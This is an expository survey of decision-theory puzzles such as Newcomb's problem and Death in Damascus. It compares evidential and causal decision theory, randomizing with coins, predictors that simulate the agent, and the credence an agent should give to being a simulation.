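Judging by Neal's account, Ahmed takes a position between these two in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He discusses an experiment in which Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a program developed at MIT had predicted their choice by analysing their earlier answers. There was no such program. Of the 40, 65% took one box. Ahmed suspects they thought the program had identified the cause of their initial inclinations. He argues that because they knew what their inclinations were, they should have taken both boxes according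 to EDT, and that this wasn't a genuine Newcomb problem. Neal agrees with the reasoning but sees little reason to think the subjects believed this about the program.

However, an inclination is only where your deliberation starts. Ahmed argues elsewhere, about the Prisoner's Dilemma, that the tickle defence can fail if the common cause affects how a person deliberates. (Neal finds this odd, because Ahmed calls the same idea absurd in the smoking lesion case.) You might know all your initial beliefs and desires but not how the last step of your reasoning will turn out, because you haven't taken it yet. If the predictor can foresee that step, you learn something new about the box from your choice.

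If you decide by coin, the last step is the toss, and neither you nor an odds predictor knows how it will land. You both know the coin's odds, p, so the result gives you no evidence about what is in the box. Ahmed's reply needs a predictor who can know more about your decision than you do, which an outcome predictor can but an odds predictor can't. So EDT and CDT disagree about which coin to take, but once you know which coin you have, they agree about what to do when it lands.

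### When thinking about the toss changes the odds

This conclusion assumes that p, the probability that you one-box, equals the probability that the coin lands on one-boxing. But you don't have to follow the coin, so the two can differ.

Suppose you choose the coin with a 0.8 chance of one-boxing, and it lands on one-boxing. You work out that the box is full and that both theories now recommend taking both boxes, so you ignore the coin and do so. If you always reason like this, your probability of one-boxing is 0 rather than 0.8, and a predictor who knew how you think will have left the box empty.

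More generally, if the coin lands on one-boxing with probability c and you ignore that result with probability r, you one-box with probability c(1 − r). With a 0.8 coin and a threshold of 0.5, you can ignore 37.5% of the "one box" results and still find the million. You then one-box with probability 0.5 and expect $1,000,500, the same as with a fair coin, so ignoring some results is equivalent to choosing a different coin.

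Suppose you know your real odds of one-boxing, including the chance that you will go against the toss. Whatever those odds are, the opaque box is equally likely to be full whether you take one box or both, so EDT recommends taking both. An agent who reliably follows that advice has odds of 0. So an evidential decision theorist who is certain of their odds and can reconsider after the toss must be a two-boxer, and gets $1,000.

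But you may know your coin's odds without knowing whether you'll obey it. Suppose that among people whose coins have a 0.8 chance of landing on one-boxing, half always obey the coin and half always take both boxes. The predictor knows which group each person is in and fills the box for anyone whose actual chance of one-boxing is at least 0.5. Your coin lands on one-boxing. If you take one box, you must be one of the people who obey, so the box is full and you get $1,000,000. If you take both, you must be in the other group, so the box is empty and you get $1,000. EDT now recommends obeying the coin, even though you know its odds. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, so the two theories disagree about whether to obey the toss.

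Ahmed's point about the last step applies here too. The last step is your decision to obey the coin, and the predictor knows about it before you do. EDT and CDT are sure to agree about the toss only if you already know what you'll do with the result. You could arrange that by having a machine take the boxes according to the toss, but then there's no decision left to apply either theory to.

Huttegger studies a version of the problem in which your probabilities for your own acts change gradually as you think. He starts from a model by Brian Skyrms in which you become more confident that you'll choose whichever act currently looks better by EDT's standard. If one-boxing stays strong evidence of a full box throughout, you'll almost always end up one-boxing. To represent Eells's idea, Skyrms supposed that this evidence weakens as you become more certain of what you'll do, and vanishes when you're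 completely certain.

Skyrms showed that deliberation then has two stable end points. You end up either certain you'll take both boxes, or almost sure you'll take one but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". The doubts remain because certainty would remove the evidence that makes one-boxing attractive.

How close to certainty you get depends on the prizes. The two acts look equally good when a full box is only 0.001 more probable if you one-box than if you take both. Suppose this difference is 0.8 when you're completely undecided and falls to zero along a parabola as you approach certainty either way. Then you'd settle at a probability of one-boxing of about 99.97%, unless you started out more than 99.97% sure that you'd take both.

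Huttegger thinks it's a mistake to stop when the acts look equally good. If your act is still evidence about the box, you have more to learn about your own inclinations and should keep thinking. In his model, the evidence keeps getting weaker whether or not you're close to a decision. You may lean towards one box for a while, but you eventually become certain that you'll take both. If each round of reflection halved a difference of 0.8, for example, the difference would drop below 0.001 in the tenth round.

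*Metatickles and Ratificationism* points out that this kind of agreement with CDT is easiest to get in problems like Newcomb's, where one act is better in every state of the world. In problems without such an act, the deliberation Eells describes may not settle on the right one.

Huttegger's result also requires that you choose purely on the basis of your beliefs, your desires and your decision rule. He accepts that it can fail if you think the predictor knows more about how you make decisions than you do, and he doesn't think this belief is irrational. Someone who isn't sure they'll obey their coin is in this situation. David Lewis had made a related objection to the tickle defence. He thought the defence showed that a fully rational person can't face a Newcomb problem, but that decision theory should also cover people who are only partly rational. Huttegger answers that he wants to compare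 the best versions of the two theories, and that whether people can live up to them is a separate question.

Going by the payoffs, an evidential decision theorist would do better to stop deliberating early. Suppose the predictor can foresee the probabilities your deliberation will end with, and you then act at random with those probabilities. If you stop where Skyrms's model does, you win about $999,700 on average under the proportional rule and slightly more than $1,000,000 under a threshold of 0.5. If you keep going, as Huttegger recommends, you win $1,000 under either rule.

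## A predictor that runs several simulations of the agent

A predictor that only sees sample runs knows less about you than an odds predictor does. But if the simulated copies of you have the same thoughts and see the same boxes, you can't tell whether you're the real agent or one of the simulations.

### You may be the simulation

Aaronson proposed this as a solution to Newcomb's problem in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) made the same argument the following year. Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He imagines someone choosing between the boxes whose mind drifts to a summer camp, a counsellor and some hidden candy bars, and who takes one box because "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar" has an odd number of letters. The predictor would have to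 foresee the whole train of thought to foresee that choice.

Aaronson calls predicting how many boxes you'll take "you-complete". In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if solving it would let you solve every other problem in the class. On his view, anyone who can reliably predict your choice must be running a copy of you, and the copy will be as convinced as you are that it's the real one.

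Suppose the predictor simulates you once and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. You think you're equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, and you want the real participant to get as much money as possible. Then:

- if you're real, taking one box instead of two loses $1,000
- if you're the simulation, taking one box instead of two puts $1,000,000 in the real box

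One-boxing is therefore better on average by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This is a CDT calculation because it uses only the effects of your act. It doesn't require backward causation, since the simulation chooses before the predictor fills the box. One-boxing is better as long as your credence that you're the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

In Neal's version, the real and simulated participants make the same choice with probability R, the predictor's accuracy. EDT then favours one-boxing by $999,000 × R. With R close to 1, this is nearly twice the CDT figure, because EDT also counts your choice as evidence that the other copy will one-box. If R were 0.5, your choice would be no evidence about the other copy's, and both theories would favour one-boxing by $499,500.

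Neal thinks only detailed simulation could make a predictor nearly perfect. If he's right, the intuition that we should one-box against such a predictor doesn't favor EDT over CDT, since both recommend one-boxing. He still recommends two-boxing against a decent predictor that only sorts people into categories, because it doesn't simulate anyone. He finds it strange that philosophers often mentioned simulation without seeing that it changes what CDT recommends. In 1979 David Lewis suggested predicting his own choice by making a replica of himself and watching whether it took its thousand, but he didn't ask how he would know that he wasn't the replica.

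Randomizing doesn't help you if the predictor runs a single simulation. In that case F(p) = p, and one-boxing is better by $499,500 whatever probability of one-boxing you expect the other copy to use.

### Three simulations and a majority vote

A predictor that can't measure your brain exactly could put some randomness into its simulation, run it several times and predict the majority choice. Neal works through the case of three runs. He considers only participants who randomize on purpose, not runs that differ because one copy gets distracted halfway through an argument. Each of the four copies, three simulated and one real, independently one-boxes with the same probability p.

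The box is full if at least two of the three simulations one-box. All three do so with probability p³, and there are three ways for exactly two to do so, each with probability p²(1 − p). So

F(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

and your average winnings are

V(p) = 1,000,000(3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is 6,000,000·p(1 − p) − 1,000, which is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. The larger solution, p = 0.999833, gives the highest average, $1,000,000.08, which is eight cents more than the agent gets by one-boxing with certainty.

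The amount is tiny, but the reason for it doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If you two-box with a small probability e, you gain $1,000 × e on average. You only lose the million if at least two of the three simulations two-box, which has a probability of about 3e². For a small enough e, the average gain is bigger than the average loss.

All of that is from the point of view of someone choosing odds in advance. Neal then asks whether the odds would still look right to one of the four copies while it is deciding. You have a 1/4 chance of being the real participant, in which case one-boxing costs you $1,000. You have a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, and then your act matters only if the other two simulations disagree with each other, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one-boxing is

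−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

Setting this to zero gives p(1 − p) = 1/6,000 again. At p = 0.999833, the two acts are equally good, so you have no reason to overrule your coin, whichever way it lands.

With an odds predictor, an evidential decision theorist who knew their odds and could reconsider after the toss always took both boxes, because the predictor had never seen the toss. Here, the toss you see may be one of the three simulated tosses that the predictor counts, which can give you a reason to follow the coin.

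EDT and CDT give the same figure because you know p. The other copies' acts depend on p and on their own tosses, so p screens off your act from theirs. If your coin comes up two-box, that's no evidence that theirs did too. Both theories therefore count only the effects of your own act.

The argument works only if the tosses are independent. If you use Neal's phone-number trick instead of a coin, every accurate simulation of you has the same phone number. All three runs would then give the same answer as you, and the vote would be no different from a single run. Neal suspects that some arguments for one-boxing rest on the idea that you and your simulations are one person who must always choose alike. He takes the gain from independent tosses to refute this idea.

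CDT won't necessarily lead you to p = 0.999833, though. Suppose you expect all the other copies to two-box. Your vote can't change the majority, so one-boxing loses $250 on average (a quarter of $1,000), and you two-box too. Always two-boxing is therefore ratifiable and wins $1,000. The smaller solution of p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, p = 0.000167, is also ratifiable and averages $999.92. It isn't stable, because if you expect the others to one-box slightly more often, one-boxing looks better and you move further from this solution. Neal checks that p = 0.999833 is stable.

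One-boxing with certainty was the only ratifiable choice with a single simulation, but it isn't ratifiable here. If the other copies are sure to one-box, your vote isn't needed and you may as well take the extra thousand.

### More simulations

With an odd number n of simulations, you have a 1/(n + 1) chance of being real, and your vote as a simulation matters only if the other n − 1 split evenly. By the same calculation, the two acts are equally good when the chance of an even split is 1 in 1,000n. With 101 simulations, that chance is 1 in 101,000, which is about how often 100 tosses of a biased coin split 50–50 if it lands on one side with probability 0.70.

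| Simulations | Best odds of one-boxing | Average winnings | Prediction matches the real act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | 99.98% |
| 11 | 0.946 | $1,000,045 | 94.6% |
| 101 | 0.703 | $1,000,287 | 70.3% |
| 1,001 | 0.571 | $1,000,426 | 57.1% |
| Threshold rule at 0.5 | 0.5 | $1,000,500 | 50% |

As the number of simulations grows, the results approach those of a threshold rule at 0.5. The predictor estimates the probabilities with which you choose more accurately, but it predicts your choice less accurately because you can safely two-box more often.

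The agent still needs to one-box with a probability somewhat above one half. An agent who tosses a fair coin against 101 simulations finds the box full only half the time and averages $500,500, rather than the $1,000,500 it would average if the box were always full. If the agent one-boxes with probability 0.703, the box is empty about once in 100,000 games.

### How likely you are to be a copy

Equal credence in being each copy seems natural when the number of copies is fixed, but it's less obvious when the predictor may not simulate you at all. Cooper and colleagues describe a 75%-accurate predictor that flips a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor simulates you once and copies the simulation's choice. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the box at random. One argument is that you have a 1/4 chance of being the simulation, because heads and tails are equally likely and, on tails,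 you're equally likely to be either copy. The other argument is that the chance is 1/3, because if the game were repeated many times, a third of all the copies facing the boxes would be simulations.

This is the same dispute as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake someone once or twice depending on a coin toss, erase their memory in between, and ask how likely it is that the coin landed heads. People who answer 1/2 are called halfers, and those who answer 1/3 are called thirders. Neal thought in 2006 that the arguments for 1/3 were conclusive.

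Cooper and colleagues adopt a rule called Generalised Thirding, which Piccione and Rubinstein proposed in 1997 under another name. Under this rule, your credence in being at a particular decision point is the expected number of times that point occurs, divided by the expected total for all decision points. In the coin case, the expected number is 1/2 each for a real participant after heads, a real participant after tails and a simulation, so each gets a credence of 1/3.

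Both halfers and thirders should one-box against this predictor, halfers by a margin of $249,250 and thirders by $332,667. They disagree only when the predictor is barely better than chance. For example, a predictor that simulates you in 0.14% of games and otherwise fills the box at random is right 50.07% of the time. People who one-box against it average $400 more than people who two-box. A thirder one-boxes, but a halfer calculates that one-boxing loses about $299 and takes both boxes. Thirders switch to one-boxing at an accuracy of 50.05%, the same threshold as EDT, and halfers switch at about 50.1%.

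This match arises because, under Generalised Thirding, the advantage of one-boxing, as CDT calculates it, is the slope of V(p) divided by the expected number of copies. If the predictor is certain to run one simulation, that's $999,000 / 2 = $499,500. With three, it's the slope divided by four, which is why Neal's two calculations gave the same odds. If the best odds lie strictly between 0 and 1, V(p) is flat there and neither act looks better. If the best odds are 1, V(p) isn't falling there, so one-boxing looks at least as good as two-boxing. Either way, the odds that are best in advance are ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues prove this for every problem they can model with independent simulations, building on Piccione and Rubinstein's result for exact copies.

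The best odds may not be the only ratifiable ones, because a curve is also flat at a local minimum. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank and must each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and she counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Each time, she behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore has a 6/7 chance of being one of the six simulations.

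Dorothea's ratifiable probabilities of staying silent are 0, about 0.36 and about 0.88. On a scale where the twins get 3 each if both stay silent and 2 each if both testify, these are worth 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 to her. The last is the best she can do and the middle one is the worst.

### Which fill functions simulations can produce

The predictors so far either simulate you or behave as if they do. Cooper and colleagues ask how many other predictors you could treat the same way. They find that a predictor can produce a fill function F by running N independent simulations and acting on the results exactly when both F and 1 − F, the probability that the box is empty, can be written as polynomials in p and 1 − p of degree at most N with no negative coefficients. For example, 3p² − 2p³ qualifies despite its minus sign, because it equals p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Each term in this second form corresponds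 to a possible set of results, such as two simulations one-boxing and one not, and its coefficient determines how often the predictor fills the box when it sees those results.

The function 4p(1 − p) fails the test. A predictor with this rule always fills the box if you decide by flipping a fair coin, and always leaves it empty if you're certain to one-box or certain to two-box. A predictor that runs N simulations can't do this. It has to leave the box empty whenever all N simulations two-box, because people who always two-box must find it empty. But if you flip a fair coin, all N simulations two-box with probability 1 in 2ᴺ, so you can't be certain of a full box.

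By running more simulations, the predictor can get as close as it likes to applying its rule to your true odds. It runs N simulations, treats the fraction that one-box as your true odds of one-boxing, and applies the rule to that fraction. For the indecision rule with 100 simulations, deciding by a fair coin gets you a full box 99% of the time. Cooper and colleagues show that this works for any continuous F, meaning one without jumps, and that the best odds against the approximate predictors approach the best odds against the original one as N grows. Since the best odds against each approximate predictor are ratifiable, a causal decision theorist can get arbitrarily close to the best odds in the original problem.

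This result is weaker than it sounds. Cooper and colleagues point out that adding tiny ripples to an approximation can leave it close to F. Each ripple can create a new flat spot in V(p), and enough of them can make almost any odds ratifiable. The best odds are still special because every sequence of approximations that converges to F has ratifiable odds that approach them.

If F is smooth as well as continuous, Cooper and colleagues don't need the approximations. Their rule, Generalised Generalised Thirding, gives you some credence that your choice is the prediction itself, with a weight that depends on how strongly the prediction responds to your odds. The best odds are again always ratifiable, and the predictor doesn't have to simulate anyone.

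### Rules that jump

No finite number of simulations can reproduce a threshold rule, because the rule isn't continuous. That isn't always a problem. Nozick's rule, in the form that depends only on your probability p of one-boxing, also has a jump, because it fills the box only if p = 1. A predictor could approximate it by filling the box only if all N simulations one-box, so that F(p) = pᴺ. One-boxing for certain is then the best choice and ratifiable for every N. Agents who are almost certain to one-box do better under the approximation. With p = 0.999, an agent would average about $368,000 against 1,000 simulations and $1 under the exact rule.

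But the approach fails for some jumps. In a problem that Cooper and colleagues invented, a demon gives you a bottle of wine, which it poisoned the day before if it predicted that you would drink with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking 0 and drinking poisoned wine −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

Suppose you're sure that you'll follow this policy. If you're the real drinker, the wine is safe, so drinking it now would gain you 1. If you're the demon's prediction, your choice makes no difference, because the real you isn't going to drink anyway. Drinking looks better overall, so the best policy isn't ratifiable.

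Cooper and colleagues prove that you can't fix this by changing your beliefs about which copy you are, as long as those beliefs meet two conditions. The first is that you give some credence to being any exact copy of yourself that has a chance of existing, and think that your act makes the same act by that copy more likely. The second is that you give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. Both conditions seem hard to give up.

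If the demon instead simulated you once and poisoned the wine if the simulation drank, the best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, which is ratifiable. If it ran N simulations and poisoned the wine if any of them drank, the best probability would be about 1/(202N). As N grows, this ratifiable probability approaches zero, but never drinking is not ratifiable when the demon can detect any nonzero probability of drinking.

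### Predictors that read the probabilities directly

If you're a computer program, a predictor might run you once and read off the exact probability that you'll choose each act, instead of sampling your acts. Cooper and colleagues ask whether you should then reason as if you might be the copy the predictor is running.

In Newcomb's problem this works well. Suppose you're equally likely to be the copy or the real participant, and you choose a probability p of one-boxing. If you're the copy, the real box will be full with probability F(p). If you're real, you get the extra thousand with probability 1 − p. Weighting each case by one half, your expected payoff is V(p)/2 plus whatever the other copy contributes, which you can't affect. A causal decision theorist would therefore pick the probability that is best in advance, even under a threshold rule.

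The sum is this simple because the million and the thousand are separate prizes. Cooper and colleagues reject the idea because it fails when the value of your act depends on the prediction. Their example is a game in which you can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the predictor tries to put $3 in the one you won't buy. The predictor effectively runs four simulations of you. If all four simulated agents buy the same box, it puts the money in the other one. If none of them buys, it puts the money in a box picked at random. Otherwise it leaves both boxes empty.

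The best policy to adopt in advance is to buy a box about 4.6% of the time, choosing one box in about 79% of those cases and the other in about 21%. Suppose you follow this policy, favouring box 1, and think you may be a copy whose odds the predictor reads. If you're the copy, you'd rather be certain to buy box 2, so that the money goes into box 1, which the real you is more likely to buy. If you're real, you'd also rather buy box 2, because the predictor more often expects you to buy box 1. Either way, you'd rather depart from the policy, so it isn't ratifiable. The problem doesn't arise if we treat the predictor as sampling acts instead of reading odds.

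They use a similar game, with one simulation, to show that the copies must be able to randomize independently. If your copy's coin always lands the same way as yours, no plan you make in advance does better than refusing to buy. But whatever you expect the copy to do, buying the box it's less likely to choose looks better than refusing if you're the real participant, so a causal decision theorist won't settle on refusing, whatever credence they give to being the copy.

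### Could you be the simulation?

Several readers of *Dude, it's like you read my mind* doubted that the predictor needs a copy of you. One argued that it only has to know how many boxes you'll take, and that a small part of your brain might determine this. Aaronson replied that you could base your choice on any memory or feeling you liked, so the predictor would have to be ready for all of them. Another reader objected that people can't base a choice on just anything. The first reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether you'd heard of it and agreed with it.

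Aaronson's reply shows that the predictor would need a copy of each person to be right about everyone, including people who decide by counting letters. It doesn't show that predicting ordinary people requires a copy. A predictor that is right 90% of the time could be using questionnaires, in which case there may be no simulation that you could be.

Even a detailed simulation might not be conscious. Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which anything that works the way your mind does has experiences like yours. If a simulation has no experiences, you know you aren't one, because you have experiences. In that case, Neal thinks you should treat the simulation like any other method of prediction and take both boxes.

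Cooper and colleagues suggest a looser test, on which you might identify with anything that is sure to act exactly as you do, however it works inside. Their smooth version of thirding needs something like this, because it requires you to give credence to being a prediction that may not involve any thinking. It is much harder to believe that you might be such a prediction than that you might be a complete working copy of your own brain. The theorems show which beliefs would lead a causal decision theorist to accept the best odds, but not whether anyone has good reason to hold them.

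Aaronson later treated the matter as unsettled. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) lists the question of whether you should expect to "wake up" as the predictor's simulation among puzzles about identity that would become practical if anyone built such technology.

It can also be unclear how many copies there are. Neal asks whether running the same program on two computers creates one conscious being or two, and whether the answer changes if a single computer does every calculation twice to catch errors. The advice doesn't depend on this, at least if the extra copies have no influence. If the predictor runs ten simulations but ignores seven, your chance of being real drops from 1/4 to 1/11, and your chance of being a simulation that counts drops from 3/4 to 3/11. Both parts of Neal's sum shrink by the same factor, so the best odds are still 0.999833.

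### Would a simulation care about the money?

The predictor presumably switches off each simulation soon after the simulation chooses, so a simulation never spends any money. If you wouldn't care about the real participant's winnings if you were a simulation, you should decide as if you were real, because your choice affects something you care about only if you are. Neal agrees that EDT then recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking two, as in the ordinary problem.

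He thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because you're never sure you aren't the real participant, and the real participant's thoughts are almost identical to yours. He also doubts that it's coherent to care only about "me" in a sense that excludes a near-perfect copy. Who you are changes from minute to minute, so by the same standard you'd have no reason to care about your own future. Aaronson stipulates that a simulated you still aims to maximize the real you's earnings.

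The argument for one-boxing works unless you are almost completely indifferent to the real participant. Suppose that, as a simulation, you value a dollar for the real participant w times as much as a dollar for yourself. With one simulation and equal credence in being the simulation or the real participant, one-boxing is better whenever w is above 0.001. With three simulations, the balance point for the probability p of one-boxing satisfies p(1 − p) = 1/(6,000w). At w = 0.01, you'd one-box with probability 0.983, and the real participant would average about $999,160.

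Another worry is that you can't trust the boxes if you might be inside a simulation. A commenter on Aaronson's post argued that whoever runs the simulation could wait for your choice before deciding what the box contains, and that this explained the predictor's record more simply. Aaronson answered that your goal is to earn money for the real you, whose boxes obey ordinary physics, so you should assume that the simulated boxes do too.

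Neal sets aside the more extreme possibility that there are only simulations, with no real participant and no money. In that case, neither choice would win anything. Giving this possibility some credence reduces the expected gains and losses from one-boxing by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which choice is better.

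## Death in Damascus and boxes for sale: predictors that work against the agent

Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the Frustrater of Spencer and Wells tries to beat you, by hiding the money wherever it thinks you won't look. Being predictable costs you money against such a predictor, so you would benefit from a coin whose result it can't foresee. Standard CDT doesn't tell you to use the coin, though most people would expect a good decision theory to. Critics of CDT have emphasized this.

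### An appointment with Death

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known case of this kind in 1978. You meet Death in Damascus, and he tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. Death is an excellent predictor. He has already predicted where you'll be and written either Damascus or Aleppo in his appointment book, and he can't change the entry. You die if you're in the city he wrote down and live if you're in the other one.

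Suppose you decide to stay in Damascus. Then Death is probably coming to Damascus, and you'd be better off in Aleppo. But if you decide to go to Aleppo, he'll probably be there, and Damascus looks better. CDT treats Death's location as settled, so it always favours the city you've just decided against. EDT rates the two cities as equally bad and permits either choice.

Now suppose you toss a coin, and let x be the probability that you stay in Damascus. If Death is an outcome predictor, he foresees how the coin lands and writes down that city, so you die whatever x is. If he's an odds predictor, he knows x but not how the coin lands. He could wait in the city where you're more likely to be, or he could copy you and pick Damascus with probability x. Your chances of survival are then:

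| Probability of staying (x) | Death foresees the toss | Death goes to the likelier city | Death copies your probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

If travellers choose their city by tossing a fair coin, half of them survive against either kind of odds predictor, and fewer survive with a biased coin. No strategy can guarantee a better survival rate than half, because Death could always choose his city by tossing a fair coin too.

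### Ratifying the coin

In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) used the coin to defend CDT. He gave an exact definition of Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. U_A(B) is the expected value of act B by CDT's standard, calculated with the beliefs you'd have if you were sure you were going to do A. A is ratifiable if U_A(A) is at least as large as U_A(B) for every available B.

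Let meeting Death be worth −100 and escaping be worth 0. If you're sure that you'll stay, you're nearly sure that Death is coming to Damascus, so staying is worth about −100 and leaving about 0. Staying therefore isn't ratifiable, and by the same reasoning neither is leaving. But if you're sure that you'll toss a fair coin, and you have no idea which city Death chose in response, then staying, leaving and tossing are all worth −50. Tossing is ratifiable because neither staying nor leaving is better. Tossing a coin that keeps you in Damascus with probability 0.6 isn't ratifiable, because a Death who goes to the likelier city will be in Damascus, so leaving for certain is worth 0 while tossing is worth −60.

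Harper recommends choosing the option that CDT ranks highest among the ratifiable ones. This can overrule ordinary CDT. If you think Death is in Aleppo, staying in Damascus has the highest expected value, but Harper's rule forbids it, because deciding to stay would be evidence that Death is in Damascus. If no option is ratifiable, he accepts that CDT recommends nothing. He compares this to ordinary game theory, where players in games of pure conflict often have to randomize. A fair coin guarantees an expected value of −50 whatever Death does, and an opponent who knew you were using a biased coin could exploit the bias.

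His defence assumes that Death can predict which coin you choose but not how it lands.

Harper has two other examples in which mixing does more than break a tie. The first is a shell game by Brian Skyrms, whose model of deliberation Huttegger used for Newcomb's problem. You take whatever is under one of three shells, and a very good predictor has filled them like this:

| Predicted choice | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
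|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | $0 | $200 | $20 |

The only single shell you can ratify is shell 1, which pays 10 cents. But you can also ratify choosing shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3. If the predictor's forecasts follow the same probabilities, this mixture pays $73.33 on average.

The other example was Reed Richter's objection to CDT. You and a partner each choose between two acts, and you expect your partner to choose as you do. You get 10 each if you both choose the first act, 100 each if you choose differently, and −1,000 each if you both choose the second. Richter thought you should obviously choose the first. CDT doesn't stably recommend it, because if your partner is choosing the first act, you'd gain 90 by choosing the second. Harper's answer is to choose the first with probability 0.9244. If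 your partner uses the same probability and you randomize independently, you average 16.8, more than the 10 you get from Richter's recommendation.

### Where deliberation settles

You may not need a coin to end up with a mixture. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, two causal decision theorists, both use Skyrms's idea that your beliefs about what you'll do change as you deliberate. Levinstein and Soares (2020) work through Joyce's version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, using an example where your life is worth $1,000 to you, travelling to Aleppo costs $1, and Death never makes a mistake.

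Suppose you start out 90% sure that you'll stay. Then you're 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 and leaving is worth $899. Joyce doesn't think you should leave yet, because you've learned something by doing the calculation. You regard yourself as someone who does what looks best, so you should now think it more likely that you'll leave. But then Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, and you have to calculate again. If you adjust your beliefs gradually, you stop when the two cities look equally good, which is when your probability s of staying satisfies

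1,000(1 − s) = 1,000s − 1

This gives s = 0.5005. At this point you've taken everything you know into account, and you still haven't decided.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what happens next. Harper thinks that the traveller has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device" and, if forced to choose, will pick a city as randomly as a fair coin toss would, without using a coin. Joyce allows the traveller to go to either city, and Lu explains in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation defending CDT, that on this view he can use any arbitrary tie-breaker. Arntzenius thinks that CDT tells the traveller what to believe at the end of deliberation, but not which act is then rational.

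Levinstein and Soares object that these travellers behave strangely if Death can foresee how they break the tie. Slightly fewer than half of them pay $1 to go to Aleppo, where they're certain to die, even though they could have stayed and died in Damascus without paying.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that Huttegger's attempt to reconcile EDT and CDT needs further, questionable assumptions in the same example. Which city is better depends on where Death is, so removing the evidence your choice gives you about his location doesn't settle where to go.

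### Paying for the toss

Ahmed's 2014 paper *Dicing with Death* uses a coin toss to argue against CDT. Death can predict anything you decide for yourself. For a small fee, a merchant offers to tell you the result of a fair coin toss that Death can't foresee. If you pay and follow the toss, you have a 50% chance of surviving. Otherwise you'll almost certainly die.

Let your life be worth 10, let the fee be Δ, and let d be your probability that Death is in Damascus. By CDT's standard:

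- staying is worth 10(1 − d)
- going to Aleppo is worth 10d
- buying the toss is worth 5 − Δ

CDT's values for staying and leaving add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more. If you think the two cities are equally dangerous, each option is worth exactly 5, the same as the coin toss before the merchant's fee. If you think one city is safer, choosing it is worth more than 5. CDT therefore never recommends paying, however small the fee. EDT values staying and leaving at about 0, so it recommends buying the toss at any price below about 5, or half the value of your life.

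In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who suspects they might be the predictor's simulation has a reason to one-box, but that suspicion doesn't help here. A simulated traveller who picks Damascus sends Death to Damascus, which is good for the real traveller only if they go to Aleppo. So each copy wants to pick the city that the other doesn't. Each city is worth 10 times the probability that the other copy picks the opposite one, and the two values still add up to 10.

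### The causalists' replies

Lu's first reply is that you shouldn't pay for randomness when you can get it for free. You could toss the penny you would have given the merchant, or rely on Harper's internal chance device. CDT's advice to turn the merchant down would then be correct.

This works only if Death can't foresee your free method. Wolfgang Schwarz, another causal decision theorist, worked through the possibilities in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. CDT leaves you undecided between the cities, and some tie-breaker then picks one. The average results depend on what Death can foresee:

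| Death can foresee | Following CDT | Following EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-breaker | 0 | 5 − Δ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's case is the third row, and Schwarz points out that CDT does better in the first two. This comparison is a little unfair to EDT. CDT does better in those rows only because being undecided works as a free coin toss that Death can't foresee. If staying undecided counted as an option, EDT would choose it too, and the two theories would tie.

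Schwarz also denies that CDT leaves you undecided in the third row, arguing that no decision or state of indecision is stable there. If you stayed undecided, you'd be sure to die, because Death foresees the tie-breaker. But you'd think he was equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to one of them would look better. You can't settle on a city either, because you'd expect Death to be there and the other city would look better. And if you're sure that you'll buy the toss, Death is again equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to Aleppo saves you the fee.

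He admits this is "a little awkward", but thinks it fits our intuitions when the price is high. Suppose you have to give up both arms for the toss. Once you're confident that you'll buy it, you'd surely rather go to Aleppo, where you'd have the same chance of surviving and keep your arms. Schwarz suggests that decision theory may have nothing to recommend here, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable states. A rule that picks the state with the highest expected value recommends buying the toss, as Ahmed wanted.

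Lu doubts that the third row makes sense, because Death would have to predict how you break a tie when you can't predict it yourself. He might study your past behaviour, but you've never faced this choice before. He might simulate your reasoning, but Lu thinks the simulation would only reach the point where the two cities look equally good. These objections don't rule out such a prediction. A traveller who always breaks ties by staying put is easy to predict, and a simulation detailed enough to include the tie-breaker would predict anyone else's choice.

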